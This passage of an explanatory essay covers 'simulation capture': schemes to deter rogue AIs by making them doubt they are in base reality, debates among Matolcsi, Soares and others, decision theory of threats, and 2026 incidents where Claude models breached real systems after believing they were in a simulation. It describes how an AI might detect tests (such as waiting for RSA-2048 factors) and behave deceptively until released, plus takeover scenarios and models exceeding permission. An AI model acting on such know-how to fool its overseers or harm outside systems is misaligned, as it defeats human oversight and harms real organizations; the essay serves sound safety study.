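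A real AI that spares humanity may lose more than one planet. It could launch its first spacecraft sooner if it turned the whole Earth into a factory, and every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that this yearly loss is about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for alien civilizations that may be expanding toward us, Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million from a year's delay. He would raise the reward to make up for this loss, and he thinks enough people would contribute to cover the increase.

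A rogue AI in base reality will take the offer only if it thinks that humanity, or a civilization much like it, had a reasonable chance of succeeding. Matolcsi says that if this chance was low, the successful civilizations can make up for it by running more simulations. In his example, civilizations succeed half the time and run two simulations whenever they do. He thinks an AI that knows only this should be two-thirds confident that it is simulated. That answer assumes that the AI should give more weight to worlds with more observers. If it instead keeps each world's prior probability, its credence is one half, however many simulations are run.

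The two rules differ more when success is unlikely. If civilizations succeed 1% of the time and run a thousand simulations when they do, the AI's credence in being simulated is 91% under the rule Matolcsi uses and 1% under the other. At 1%, the AI won't give up a planet for a reward of ten planets, but it will for a hundred. So the plan can work under either rule, as long as humanity offers a larger reward in each simulation when running more simulations wouldn't help.

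The plan fails under both rules if the chance of success was small enough. Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks it may have been. He assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he argues that someone who gives humanity even odds of surviving is only describing their own uncertainty, and that the outcome may already be the same in almost every branch. If saving us took 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the failed branches would outnumber the successful ones by about 40 billion trillion to one. Even if the survivors traded away everything they had, they would struggle to get back one star for each failed branch.

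Matolcsi replied that the AI should consider not only successful branches that split off from ours recently but also civilizations whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, provided that they are similar enough to have made the same sort of promise. He and another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, added that if luck and effort could change so little, there would be no point in working on AI safety. Soares agreed that chance events could change much more over decades than over the last few years.

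Matolcsi also suggests ways for the simulators to make the AI doubt its own estimate. They could simulate civilizations that are less careful than most, so that an AI created by a careless civilization would suspect that more careful ones exist. Or they could interfere with a simulated AI's thinking so that it always concludes that humanity had no chance. A real AI that reached this conclusion then couldn't trust it. (Matolcsi isn't sure this would be ethical.)

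The AI must also believe that the survivors would give it the promised reward. The commenter Wei Dai pointed out that nothing we do today can bind people in the far future, who may think that ten planets is too much to give up for a danger they have already escaped. Matolcsi compared his promise to a child's vow to spend one hundred-millionth of his adult fortune on action figures, which he thinks the adult would probably keep. Turchin thought a young AI wouldn't know what future people would do either, and would put the chance of getting the reward at about a half. That would do little damage to the plan, because humanity could roughly double the reward to compensate.

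### Simulations on the other side

Another commenter on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that a victorious AI could use much the same defense as Dr. Evil in the brain race. After wiping out humanity, it could simulate many young AIs and let them do as they like.

The AI would have a huge advantage in this contest if it nearly always defeated humanity. If humanity wins one time in a million and then runs a billion simulations, it runs an average of a thousand for every real takeover. A victorious AI can reduce a young AI's credence that it is in one of humanity's simulations to about 1% by running only 100,000 of its own, a ten-thousandth as many as humanity.

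Matolcsi answered that running the simulations takes relatively few resources, and that the AI would also have to offer larger rewards than humanity does. His answer is consistent with the odds if the young AI wants real planets. Without the extra simulations, the young AI is a thousand times as likely to be in one of humanity's simulations as in base reality. The extra simulations make both possibilities less likely by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If the young AI is in one of the extra simulations, sparing the humans neither gains nor loses it a real planet, so it should still spare them. To change that decision, the victorious AI would have to give planets to simulated AIs for killing people, and an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give away more than one planet to save one.

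### Guessing which AI to simulate

Soares had another objection, which would apply even if humanity's chances had been good. The simulators don't know which rogue AI would have defeated them. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, so the simulators have to guess. The entropy of their guess, in bits, measures how many possibilities it covers. If the entropy is N bits and every possibility is equally likely, the chance of matching a given AI is 2 to the power −N.

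With three bits, there are eight equally likely kinds of AI. If the simulators pick one at random, they have a one in eight chance of picking the kind we get. With 30 bits, the chance is about one in a billion. To be sure of including our AI, they would have to simulate about a billion kinds and offer ten planets to each. With 75 bits, they would again struggle to offer even one star to each kind. Soares argued that the real AI should therefore be almost certain it isn't in any of these simulations.

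Matolcsi replied that the simulated AI doesn't have to match the real one, because it is enough that the real AI can't tell whether it is real. He asked readers to imagine a universe with only two AIs, one in base reality and the other in a simulation run by aliens. One wants paperclips, the other wants corkscrews, and their worlds differ in many other ways. God tells both AIs all this and adds that the simulated AI will get ten real planets if it gives up one, while the real AI will just lose any planet it gives up. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet, even though the aliens made no attempt to copy the real AI.

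Another commenter, habryka, objected that an AI with good enough judgment could tell whether it was the kind of AI that arises in base reality or only in simulations. The corkscrew AI might know, for example, that nobody builds a corkscrew AI by accident. He later said he hadn't thought very hard about the context. Matolcsi thought the AI would be guessing just as much as the simulators. It knows the strength of gravity on its planet, that the people there have two eyes, and the name of the person whose company built it, but it doesn't know how common such facts are in real worlds. Each fact is equally surprising whether the world is real or simulated, so the facts don't change the odds.

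The example with eight kinds of AI shows when this reply works. Suppose there is one real AI and one simulated AI, and one of them discovers that it is kind 5. Suppose also that only kinds 5 and 6 ever arise in base reality and that they are equally likely, though not everyone knows this.

| Who knows that only kinds 5 and 6 arise | Chance of kind 5 in base reality, as the AI sees it | Chance of kind 5 in the simulation | Odds that the AI is real |
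|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 to 1 |
| The AI, but not the simulators | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 to 1 |
| The AI and the simulators | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |

The amount of entropy makes no difference by itself. With 30 bits on both sides, the two one-in-a-billion chances would still cancel. The AI gains an advantage only if it knows more than the simulators about which AIs really arise. In the middle row it knows two bits more, which the simulators can make up for by using four times the resources, but they couldn't make up for a difference of 75 bits.

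Matolcsi sees no reason why a young rogue AI would know more about how to tell a simulation from reality than a civilization with superintelligent advisers and the resources of many galaxies. The young AI has seen only one planet, while the simulators could have watched real civilizations develop all over their part of the universe.

Soares thought this underestimated how hard it is to sample real worlds, and used a gas as an analogy. If a gas starts compressed in one corner of a chamber and then expands, you can easily make up an arrangement of particles that looks just like the result. But almost no made-up arrangement would return to the corner if you ran time backward. Starting the simulation ten minutes earlier doesn't help much, because you then have to make up the arrangement for that earlier moment. Soares said you would basically have to start from the big bang to do as well as nature.

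This is a real difference between a natural world and a made-up one, but the AI has to be able to detect it, and no young AI can run its own world backward to the big bang. The commenter dxu argued that an ideal reasoner like AIXI would have another reason to think it was real. On this argument, a program that describes a simulated world gets less weight because it is longer, since it has to locate a civilization in the universe and then pick out one simulation. Matolcsi answered that a program for the real world also has to pick out a planet and a time, and he expected the two programs to be about equally long.

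Neither side persuaded the other, so Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that judges they both trusted would agree with him. The bet never took place, because Soares changed his mind while they were working out the terms. He conceded that the simulators' guesses need not have more entropy than nature's, since the simulators could wait until an alien civilization in their territory was about to release a rogue AI and use that one. He also conceded that rogue AIs should accept the offer even when the simulators' guesses are poor, as long as the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs don't differ from real ones in a predictable way.

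Soares still thought it would be pretty hard in practice to convince a superintelligence that it might be in base reality when it wasn't. An AI that can recognize every simulation from the inside can also recognize base reality, so the argument from matching depends on whether the AI can detect simulations. An attack by a distant superintelligence also depends on this, because the attacker may know nothing about Earth, but that protects a young AI only if the AI can spot what the attacker got wrong.

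Soares also suggested a way to do without simulations. Descendants of a successful humanity could offer every rogue AI they meet a star in exchange for a stored copy of the beings it destroyed. If rogue AIs expect such buyers, they have a reason to keep the copies. Soares didn't find this very reassuring, because other aliens might buy copies of us for reasons of their own. Matolcsi still wanted to run some simulations, partly because a rogue AI may eventually discover that no friendly aliens are within its reach.

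### Noticing that a world is real

*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* lists three signs by which an AI could recognize base reality. One is its size. It is large and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from, and it contains far more computing power than running the AI requires. Simulated test environments are usually much smaller than the AI they test.

Another sign is how the world responds to what the AI does. Suppose it uses superhuman intelligence to make a trade on the stock market, and over the next day people make a billion trades in response. Developers could easily produce a billion dumb trades, but would find it very hard to fake a billion that reflect human intelligence responding to superhuman intelligence. The third sign is that base reality has simple laws that could plausibly make up a whole world, whereas a video game with an AI added to it looks like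 something somebody built.

These are strong arguments against developers who hope to keep a superintelligence permanently unsure whether they have released it. They are weaker against a civilization with the resources of many galaxies. It could simulate the traders and a whole planet with a history, engineers and computers, which would explain the AI's existence as well as our planet does. It could also use real planets, as Matolcsi suggests, to avoid having to fake physics.

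The supplement says a superintelligence might worry a little about simulators outside the universe it knows, but would have no particular reason to think they care what happens to humans. This argument is about what the simulators want rather than whether the AI could detect them. Matolcsi disagrees with it because he thinks the people most interested in simulating Earth just before a takeover would be Earth's descendants. He expects those who share human values to have at least as good a reason to do it as rogue AIs.

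The supplement also treats mature superintelligences in other galaxies as a fairly minor concern. It says that any that meet would be about evenly matched, because technology probably has a limit that they would all reach quickly, and that they have no apparent reason to care how an AI treats humans. But Yudkowsky's distant attacker doesn't have to care about humans, and it attacks long before the target can match it. It can presumably run simulations as good as those of humanity's descendants.

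### Checks that are hard to fake

To check whether it is simulated, an AI could look for something its simulators can't compute. In *The Reverse Basilisk*, Dunning K. addresses an AI that has pretended to be friendly inside a test and is waiting to be released. It can't be sure that the world outside isn't another test, so he advises it to keep pretending forever while pursuing its real goal as best it can.

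One commenter answered with an idea from Christiano and another AI researcher, Evan Hubinger. The AI could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Multiplying the primes is quick, but finding them from the product is so hard that developers couldn't put them in a test. A deceptive AI that waited for them would pass every test.

The check works only against simulators who can't factor the number. A later civilization may well be able to, and it could show the factors to a simulated AI at whatever point they would have appeared in base reality. An AI that sees them can therefore conclude that somebody has a great deal of computing power or a better factoring method, but not that it is in base reality.

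A different commenter on *The Reverse Basilisk* argued that the AI needn't worry about more powerful simulators either. Anyone able to fool a superintelligence could also predict its actions by reading its code, without running it. Only less able programmers would need to run tests, and their simulations wouldn't be convincing enough. Others replied that creating a convincing world might be easier than predicting a mind. One imagined a simulation whose physics is correct up to a very distant digit of pi. However intelligent the AI was, it would have to calculate that many digits to notice anything wrong.

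The argument also assumes that simulators want to find out what the AI is like. Matolcsi's simulators want to affect the decisions of AIs in other worlds, and Yudkowsky's attacker wants the target to believe that copies of it exist. Both would have a reason to run simulations even if they could predict every result.

A third commenter imagined an AI noticing that its own code is a horrible mess and concluding that whoever wrote it isn't clever enough to have created such a convincing world. This is a good reason to rule out the AI's own developers as its simulators. But a later civilization could give its simulated AIs messy code, either by writing it or by taking AIs from real civilizations.

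Matolcsi tries to prevent such checks by having a simulated AI lose its reward if it starts testing before it has committed itself to sparing the humans. His examples of tests are building much smarter successors, beginning to colonize space, and running computations that would take a lot of computing power to simulate. Testing first is then the same bet as killing everyone, so the AI should commit itself before testing if it already thinks the chance that it is simulated is above one in eleven.

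The rule can't stop an AI from noticing signs that it is simulated when it isn't looking for them. The AI has to observe the world to take it over, and if the world is obviously too small or responds in the wrong way, the AI will notice without running a test. The simulators also have to recognize tests when they happen, which may be difficult if a test consists only of thinking.

The simulators' ethics could also let an AI infer that it is not simulated. Matolcsi wants every being in the simulations to end up glad that it existed. An AI that finds its existence a constant misery, and that nothing could make glad, might conclude that such simulators would never have created it, and that it is therefore free to kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this gap because he thinks the moral rule is more important and that such an AI is unlikely. An AI could also try to create a miserable being to see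 whether anyone stopped it, but Matolcsi counts that as a test, and the simulators would intervene.

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, from April 2025, proposes a more drastic way to prevent detection. Whenever a simulated agent notices an inconsistency, the simulators return its mind to an earlier state and edit it so that it doesn't notice. They could even make the agent believe false mathematics, such as a proof that nobody else could ever have challenged its power. One commenter doubted that people would ever understand a superintelligence well enough to do this to all of its thinking. The post's reply is that a friendly superintelligence could do the editing in the far future, and that the edited minds needn't be superintelligent themselves.

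If an AI took this possibility seriously, no check could reassure it, because its memory of the check succeeding might be false. But it would also have trouble working out what the simulators wanted. A commenter, evidently Matolcsi, asked how an AI that doubts logic could know that it was supposed to be kind to people and not, say, to preserve every rock. He preferred to start with simulators from histories close to our own, whose wishes would be easier for an AI to guess.

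Matolcsi's plan doesn't require the doubt to last. He expects a real AI to become more confident that it is real as it spreads through space, because fewer simulators would bother to create so large a world. By then it should already have changed its code to protect the humans on Earth, and finding out that it is real won't undo the change.

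## Believing the threat and refusing anyway

An AI that can't prove it is real can still refuse, even if it accepts that it is probably a copy and that the attacker will carry out the threat. It may care only about base reality, so threats against simulated copies don't affect its decision. Or it may have a policy of refusing, because attackers have little reason to threaten an agent that never gives in.

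### What the target cares about

For a self-interested target, yielding is better when sT > (1 − s)C. Some of Armstrong's commenters valued only base reality, so their T is zero. An agent with those values should refuse unless it is completely certain that it is a copy.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) shows how the decision that identical copies make can depend on their values. Armstrong's theory uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, the agent's values, and the fact that identical copies will decide alike, so the agent doesn't need to estimate how likely it is to be one copy or another.

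His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she gives all her winnings to a cause. At a price of x pounds, she loses x after heads, but after tails she buys two coupons and gains 2(1 − x). Her cause gains 1 − 3x/2 on average, so she should pay up to 67 pence. If she cares instead about the average of what her awakenings receive, two winning coupons are no better than one. Her expected gain is then 1/2 − x, so she should pay no more than 50 pence.

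Armstrong's method also works for threats, though he doesn't discuss them in this paper. Again, q is the probability that the attacker really runs N copies. The original and the copies choose alike, so yielding means losing C whether or not the copies exist, and refusing means losing NT if they do. The table gives the results for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million copies.

| What the target cares about | Punishment needed to make it yield |
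|---|---|
| Only base reality | No punishment inside a simulation is enough |
| The total welfare of the original and the copies | T above 0.001 C |
| Their average welfare | T above 999 C |
| Itself, meaning one particular body or running program | T above 0.001 C |
| Itself, meaning whoever has its mind | T above 999 C |

There are two selfish agents because selfishness is hard to define for an agent with copies. One identifies with a particular body and places no value on a world where only another copy exists. The other would count that copy as itself, but wouldn't care whether a second copy existed alongside it. Armstrong suspects that selfishness isn't a stable concept, since agents that could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

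The two thresholds in the table match those from the two rules for self-locating credence. The dispute about whether worlds with more observers should get more weight therefore becomes a difference in what agents value. If the target is certain that the copies exist, the two thresholds are the same, and every agent in the table except the first yields when NT is greater than C.

Caring only about base reality protects the target less well if the attacker can act there. For example, the attacker could destroy a real paperclip factory each time a simulated copy of a paperclip maximizer refused. That would probably require far more resources than running a simulation.

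The values must also pick out base reality without using words like "my". Armstrong imagines two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but want different things because they live in different countries. Similarly, the goal of doing what "my programmers" want depends on who the AI's programmers are, which is why Yudkowsky's distant superintelligence can take control of an AI with that goal without a threat.

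Building an AI with such values also has a moral downside. If simulated people can suffer, an AI that ignores everything in simulations has no reason of its own to treat them well.

### Choosing for every copy at once

A target that does care about its copies needs another reason to refuse, and might start from the fact that they will all do whatever it does. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory of rational choice among philosophers, an agent considers only what its own act will cause, and one copy's act doesn't cause another's. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose a logical decision theory, the kind that Yudkowsky's distant superintelligences use. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were deciding for all its copies at once.

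The copies don't have to be exact for this to work. In Armstrong's example, each of two agents has a 50% chance of finding the coupon worth five pence more than its face value. They can still expect to make the same decision when the price is clearly low or clearly high, but not when it is within about five pence of the threshold. Slightly different copies of Dave could likewise expect to agree about an extreme threat but might disagree about a borderline one. The theory doesn't fully explain how the decisions of less similar agents depend on each other, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out this kind of dependence is perhaps their theory's largest open problem.

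Choosing for all the copies does not by itself favor refusal. Once an attack is under way, refusing everywhere leads to a loss of NT and yielding everywhere leads to a loss of C, so a target that cares about its copies should yield if NT is larger than C. It then has a reason to refuse only if it considers what would have happened before the attack.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) has an agent choose a policy, a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation, instead of a single act. In its example, a blackmailer has a computer virus. Someone designing an agent that might meet such a blackmailer would want it to refuse, so the agent should refuse even after seeing the virus released, when paying may look better. The paper credits this idea to the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion about a blackmailer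 who acts only when she expects her victim to pay.

For simulation capture, let a_y be the chance that someone attacks a target known to yield, and a_r the chance that someone attacks a target known to refuse. A yielding target loses C when attacked. A refusing one loses nothing in base reality, but its N copies each suffer T. Refusing is the better policy when

a_r × N × T < a_y × C.

If NT is 1,000 times C, refusing is better than yielding only if a reputation for refusing cuts the chance of an attack more than a thousandfold. If attackers attack half of all targets that yield, for example, they must attack fewer than one in 2,000 of those that refuse. If they attack 1% of refusers by mistake, targets that refuse lose 10C on average, while targets that yield lose only 0.5C.

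How much refusal reduces attacks depends on how well the attacker can predict whether a target will yield. Suppose an attacker attacks every target it expects to yield and no others, and that it is equally accurate about targets that would yield and targets that would refuse.

| Attacker's accuracy | How many times less often it attacks refusers | Better policy if NT = 1,000 C |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | Yield |
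| 99% | 99 | Yield |
| 99.9% | 999 | Yield, by a hair |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | Refuse |

An attacker that can copy the target perfectly should be near the bottom of the table. But for each tenfold increase in the number of copies, the attacker's accuracy needs roughly one more nine (99.9% instead of 99%, for example) before refusing is the better choice. A target that cares about its copies therefore has to worry most about attackers with plenty of computing power and low accuracy.

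Even perfect prediction may not fully protect a target that refuses, because the attacker may find out what the target will do by threatening one test copy. If the attacker punishes that copy for refusing, the target has lost T, even though the attacker goes no further. Refusing is then better than being attacked for certain only if T is smaller than C.

A selfish target has a different problem. The night before the letter arrives, Dr. Evil can happily adopt a policy of refusing, since he knows that any torture will happen to somebody else. But the man who reads the letter may be the copy who would be tortured. Armstrong assumes that agents can bind their later selves unless those selves have different preferences, and he points out that selfish copies do. Unless Dr. Evil has made it physically impossible for either man to surrender, the policy gives a selfish reader no reason to keep to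 it.

A target could also yield some of the time. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Suppose a driver who commits to going straight gains 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 in a crash, while agreeing to toss a coin to decide who swerves would gain that driver 2 on average. The other driver can swerve 97% of the time and still leave the committed driver worse off than the coin toss would have. This works because a crash is so bad for both drivers. An attacker in simulation capture, however, risks only some computing power. If that is worth a millionth of what the attacker stands to win, the attack becomes worthwhile once the target yields more than about one time in a million.

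### Whether it is too late to refuse

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds this kind of refusal insane. Suppose a blackmailer will keep your ruinous secret if you pay $1 once, and the situation will never recur. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, you already have been, and you can no longer choose to avoid it. He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

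A copy facing a thousand years of torture could make the same complaint. But if the attacker is using the copy as a test, its position differs from that of Schwarz's victim, because its refusal may spare the original from the threat, as a simulated Dave's refusal could. That doesn't help a selfish copy, or one that the attacker created only to punish it.

Schwarz accepts that an engineer might reasonably ask which decision rule would serve an agent best over its lifetime. But he says the answer depends on the agent's surroundings, since somebody might punish agents that follow functional decision theory and give everyone else great options. He would instead build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares what happens to others. He adds that changing what an agent wants can also make it refuse blackmail, without a new theory of choice. For example, it could be so proud or vengeful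 that it would rather bring a blackmailer down with it than submit.

Pride of this kind is unusually effective against copying. Let P be how much the target minds the act of giving in. A simulated copy minds it just as much as the original does, so the expected loss from yielding is now P + (1 − s)C. Adding copies shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change P, so the attacker can't win unless T is greater than P, however many copies it runs. A proud guard might hold out against a million copies if the threat is a day in prison, but probably not if it is torture.

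### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent that ignored every proposal with a condition attached would miss many good bargains, so a policy of refusal needs a way to recognize threats. (LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* reserves "blackmail" for threats to reveal information and uses "extortion" for threats in general, but most people in this debate use the words interchangeably.)

In the 2010 comments on Armstrong's post about Dave, Wei Dai worried that attackers could use simulated suffering to extort a friendly AI but not a paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obviously to ignore all threats and respond to offers of trade that benefit both sides. But he didn't know how to derive this rule, which relied on parts of decision theory that hadn't been worked out.

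Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that a threat not to make paperclips would work on a paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky answered that a wise paperclip maximizer would ignore threats to destroy paperclips and listen carefully to offers to make new ones. Nesov accepted this, but he saw no baseline for sorting proposals into harms and benefits. If you could make 1,000 paperclips and offer to make 100, you could equally be threatening to make 900 fewer than you could.

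Dai proposed as a baseline what would happen if neither side tried to influence the other. For the paperclip maximizer, the baseline is the number of paperclips people would build if it didn't want any. An unfriendly AI can push a friendly one much further below this baseline than the friendly one can push it. Dai compared them to two negotiators, one holding a hundred hostages and the other holding one.

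Nesov replied that treating inaction as the default is a human intuition with no special place in decision theory. He also doubted that the side with more hostages has an advantage if the two sides meet only once and feel no sympathy. Dai admitted that he wasn't entirely sure why his baseline was right, except that it seemed obvious. In a later post, Nesov argued that once somebody has made a threat, the default outcome is no longer possible, so comparing anything with it is strange. He suspected that calling something blackmail merely labels an unexplained feeling that one shouldn't cooperate. But he also saw the problem that, without a baseline, not blowing up your car would count as a charitable gift.

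A commenter on that post suggested distinguishing blackmail from trade by asking what the other party would do if they thought you couldn't respond to incentives. If someone who would otherwise have rescued a drowning child demands $1,000 from you first, that is blackmail. If a paperclip maximizer with no interest in children makes the same demand, it is offering a trade. The commenter also noted that an agent could get around this test by making itself sadistic, so that its threats would look like offers. The same problem had already come up in the discussion of Armstrong's post. If an AI tortures simulated people because it enjoys doing so, its offer to stop is a genuine trade, but it may have chosen a billion years ago to enjoy torture so that it could later demand something in return for stopping.

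*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how extortion could cause suffering on a vast scale, also defines trade and extortion by comparison with a default, such as what each party would have done if it were just maximizing its own utility. It describes this notion as vague. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if they would otherwise have walked past, yet most people benefit from such laws.

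Dai's baseline correctly classifies the boxed AI's demand as a threat, because an AI left to go about its own business would have no reason to create a million Daves and torture them. His original worry is a harder problem, and the rule doesn't entirely remove it. Suppose that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer both refuse all threats, and that attackers occasionally misjudge them both. The friendly AI minds the torture of simulated people, so an attacker can make NT enormous with few resources. To hurt the paperclip maximizer as badly, the attacker has to destroy or withhold real paperclips. An AI that cares about simulated people therefore needs its attackers to be much better at predicting it.

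### Who commits first

If an attacker will punish refusers whatever their policy is, then a_r equals a_y and a reputation for refusing achieves nothing. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky as arguing that an agent should always do at least as well as a rock, since it can easily behave like one, and that being able to respond to threats doesn't benefit an agent. His one exception is this kind of attacker. An agent may do worse than a rock if somebody is willing to spend resources to punish its particular way of making decisions.

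An attacker can try to become that somebody by committing in advance. At a workshop on decision theory, Yudkowsky presented a model in which a baron blackmails a countess over their affair. Each loses 100 if the baron reveals it, and paying him off transfers 10 from her to him. The baron can promise to keep quiet, promise to tell, or make telling depend on whether she pays. For each option, he assumes that she will know he has chosen it and treat it as fixed. She will pay only if he has committed to telling unless she pays, so he makes that commitment and she pays. He never has to carry out the threat, so how much it would hurt him doesn't matter.

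The baron wins because he lets his choice depend on hers while she takes his as given. They can't both be in his position. A reader asked what would stop the countess from committing never to pay. The only thing in the model that stops her is the assumption that she is the one who adapts. Another reader, discussing Armstrong's post, pointed out that by this logic anyone who might one day want to blackmail somebody should announce now that they will disregard all commitments to refuse. Potential victims have just as much reason to announce first that they will refuse.

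*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious winner when both sides can simulate each other perfectly. The attacker may see that the target will refuse, and give up, or the target may see that the attacker is committed to carrying out the threat, and yield. The essay also cites an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the side that can't predict has the advantage, because its opponent can see its commitments.

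In most versions of simulation capture, the target benefits from being easier to predict than the attacker. The AI threatening Dave has a working model of him and can confirm that he will never press the button. Dave can't look inside the AI, so he has only its word that it will go ahead with the torture. The target loses this advantage when it can model the attacker well, as the young AI does in Yudkowsky's story about distant superintelligences.

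A target might also decline to check whether its opponent has committed to a threat. One commenter asked why anyone would check when they would be better off if the opponent couldn't make a commitment. Somebody suggested that the opponent might have committed to carry out the threat against anyone who doesn't check. But then the target needs a reason to believe in that second commitment, and it can decline to check that one too.

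Another commenter proposed a compromise for the countess. She would refuse any blackmailer who would have given up after hearing that she never pays. She would pay one who would blackmail her regardless, unless somebody had deliberately made that blackmailer stubborn. This would save her from pointless losses to blackmailers who are simply irrational, and nobody would gain by becoming one. But she could follow this rule only if she knew her blackmailer's history, and a target of simulation capture would have to know the history of a superintelligence that may be in another galaxy.

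### When the target is a rogue AI

In Rolf Nelson's scheme, humanity runs the simulations. The rogue AI that Nelson hoped to deter could also use any argument that lets a friendly AI ignore threats against its copies. Caring only about base reality wouldn't help this AI, because it wants the digits of a calculation, and those are the same in a simulation. A policy of refusing to give in to threats might help it.

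One commenter argued that the rogue AI would defeat the scheme by making itself unable to understand such threats before it first looks at the outside world. Nelson made his promise decades before the AI existed, but this doesn't give him the first move. When the friendly AI later simulates the rogue AI, it will find that the rogue AI has already made itself unable to understand the promise.

Others replied that this depends on what humanity does with an AI that has made itself deaf. If humanity's policy is to switch off every copy that chooses to destroy the Earth, including those that never understood the threat, an AI that foresees this may decide not to modify itself. A commenter worked out the condition. Let P_b be the AI's chance of completing its calculation if it turns the Earth into computers, P_g its chance if it leaves the Earth alone, and P_n the probability that it is not in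 a simulation. A deaf AI succeeds only if it is real, so it should modify itself only if

P_b × P_n > P_g.

If destroying the Earth raises the AI's chance of success from 98% to 99%, the AI should modify itself only if it is at least 99% sure that it is real. The AI would have to make this calculation before looking at the world, when it has little evidence either way. The commenter concluded that people shouldn't build an AI that doesn't believe the simulation argument.

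Humanity could keep to such a policy more easily than a torturer could, because switching off a copy takes no effort and causes no pain, and the whole scheme needs few resources. But once it is clear that some kind of rogue AI always refuses, running copies of it wastes those resources. An AI that expects humanity's descendants to reason this way will conclude that nobody is simulating it. The descendants would therefore have to run copies of stubborn AIs anyway, to influence less stubborn ones.

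Another commenter thought that deterrence was certain to fail only if every AI made itself ignore threats from everyone, including people it considered irrational, and if every deterrence simulation counted as a threat. Whether a simulation counts as a threat, the subject of the dispute between Dai and Nesov, depends on what it is compared with. If people had never tried to influence rogue AIs, they wouldn't have created the copy. Compared with that, letting it run and finish its calculation is a gift, and the scheme is an offer. Compared with a copy that is already running and that nobody interferes with, switching it off is a punishment, so the scheme is a threat.

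Matolcsi's version is easier to classify as a trade. An AI that spares humanity in a simulation receives ten real planets it would not otherwise have had, and one that refuses just doesn't get them. A rogue AI that ignores threats and accepts good trades could turn Nelson down and still accept Matolcsi's offer.

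## What current AI systems do when told they are in a simulation

Nobody has reported an attempt at simulation capture on a real AI. The evidence from current systems is about the narrower question of whether an AI acts differently when it believes it is in a simulation. Most of this evidence comes from accidents in 2026, when AI models mistook the real internet for a simulated one. No attacker was running copies of these models, and nobody posing as a simulator threatened them or offered them anything.

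The accidents therefore provide no evidence about how an AI responds to the punishment T in the inequality sT > (1 − s)C. They are relevant to the right side, because an agent that is nearly sure it is simulated should give little weight to the harm it might do in base reality, and several of these models reasoned this way.

### Four accidents

In July 2026, Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve secret information (the flag) from a machine belonging to a made-up company. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the exercises.

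Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, spanning six runs, a Claude model gained access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic's initial search had missed some runs with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which record what a model reads, writes and does. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic reported on September 9 that the wider search had found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

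These models write out their reasoning between actions, so there is a record of how each one described its surroundings.

| Model | How it described the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | As part of the exercise, though never as simulated | Tried eight times to give up the task, and carried on when the command to quit didn't work |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | As real, but part of the exercise | Carried on |
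| Claude Mythos 5 | As possibly real, then as simulated | Carried on |
| Internal research model | As simulated, until it recognized a real company | Stopped |

Opus 4.7 had found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and asked the model about its target. In 89% of its answers the model said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it had permission to be there. Anthropic also reran the model from edited versions of the transcript. Adding a record that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the company in about two-thirds of the reruns. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced that share to 23%, and a firmer note from the people running the test reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7's behavior seems to have depended on whether it had permission,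 and hardly at all on whether the company was real.

Mythos 5 considered whether its surroundings were real. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing harmful software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that its surroundings were staged. According to Anthropic, it didn't recognize the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the date on the computers, which was in 2026, as proof of staging. The authorities and the date were both genuine. Mythos 5 published the software, and 15 real systems installed it. Some of these were automated security scanners, which it took for scripted actors.

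The internal research model spent much longer on the question, using about 50,000 tokens and running tests. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet. Much later, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped. In July, Anthropic found this encouraging because the model was the newest of the three then under review. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome may have been largely luck.

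### Making reality plainer

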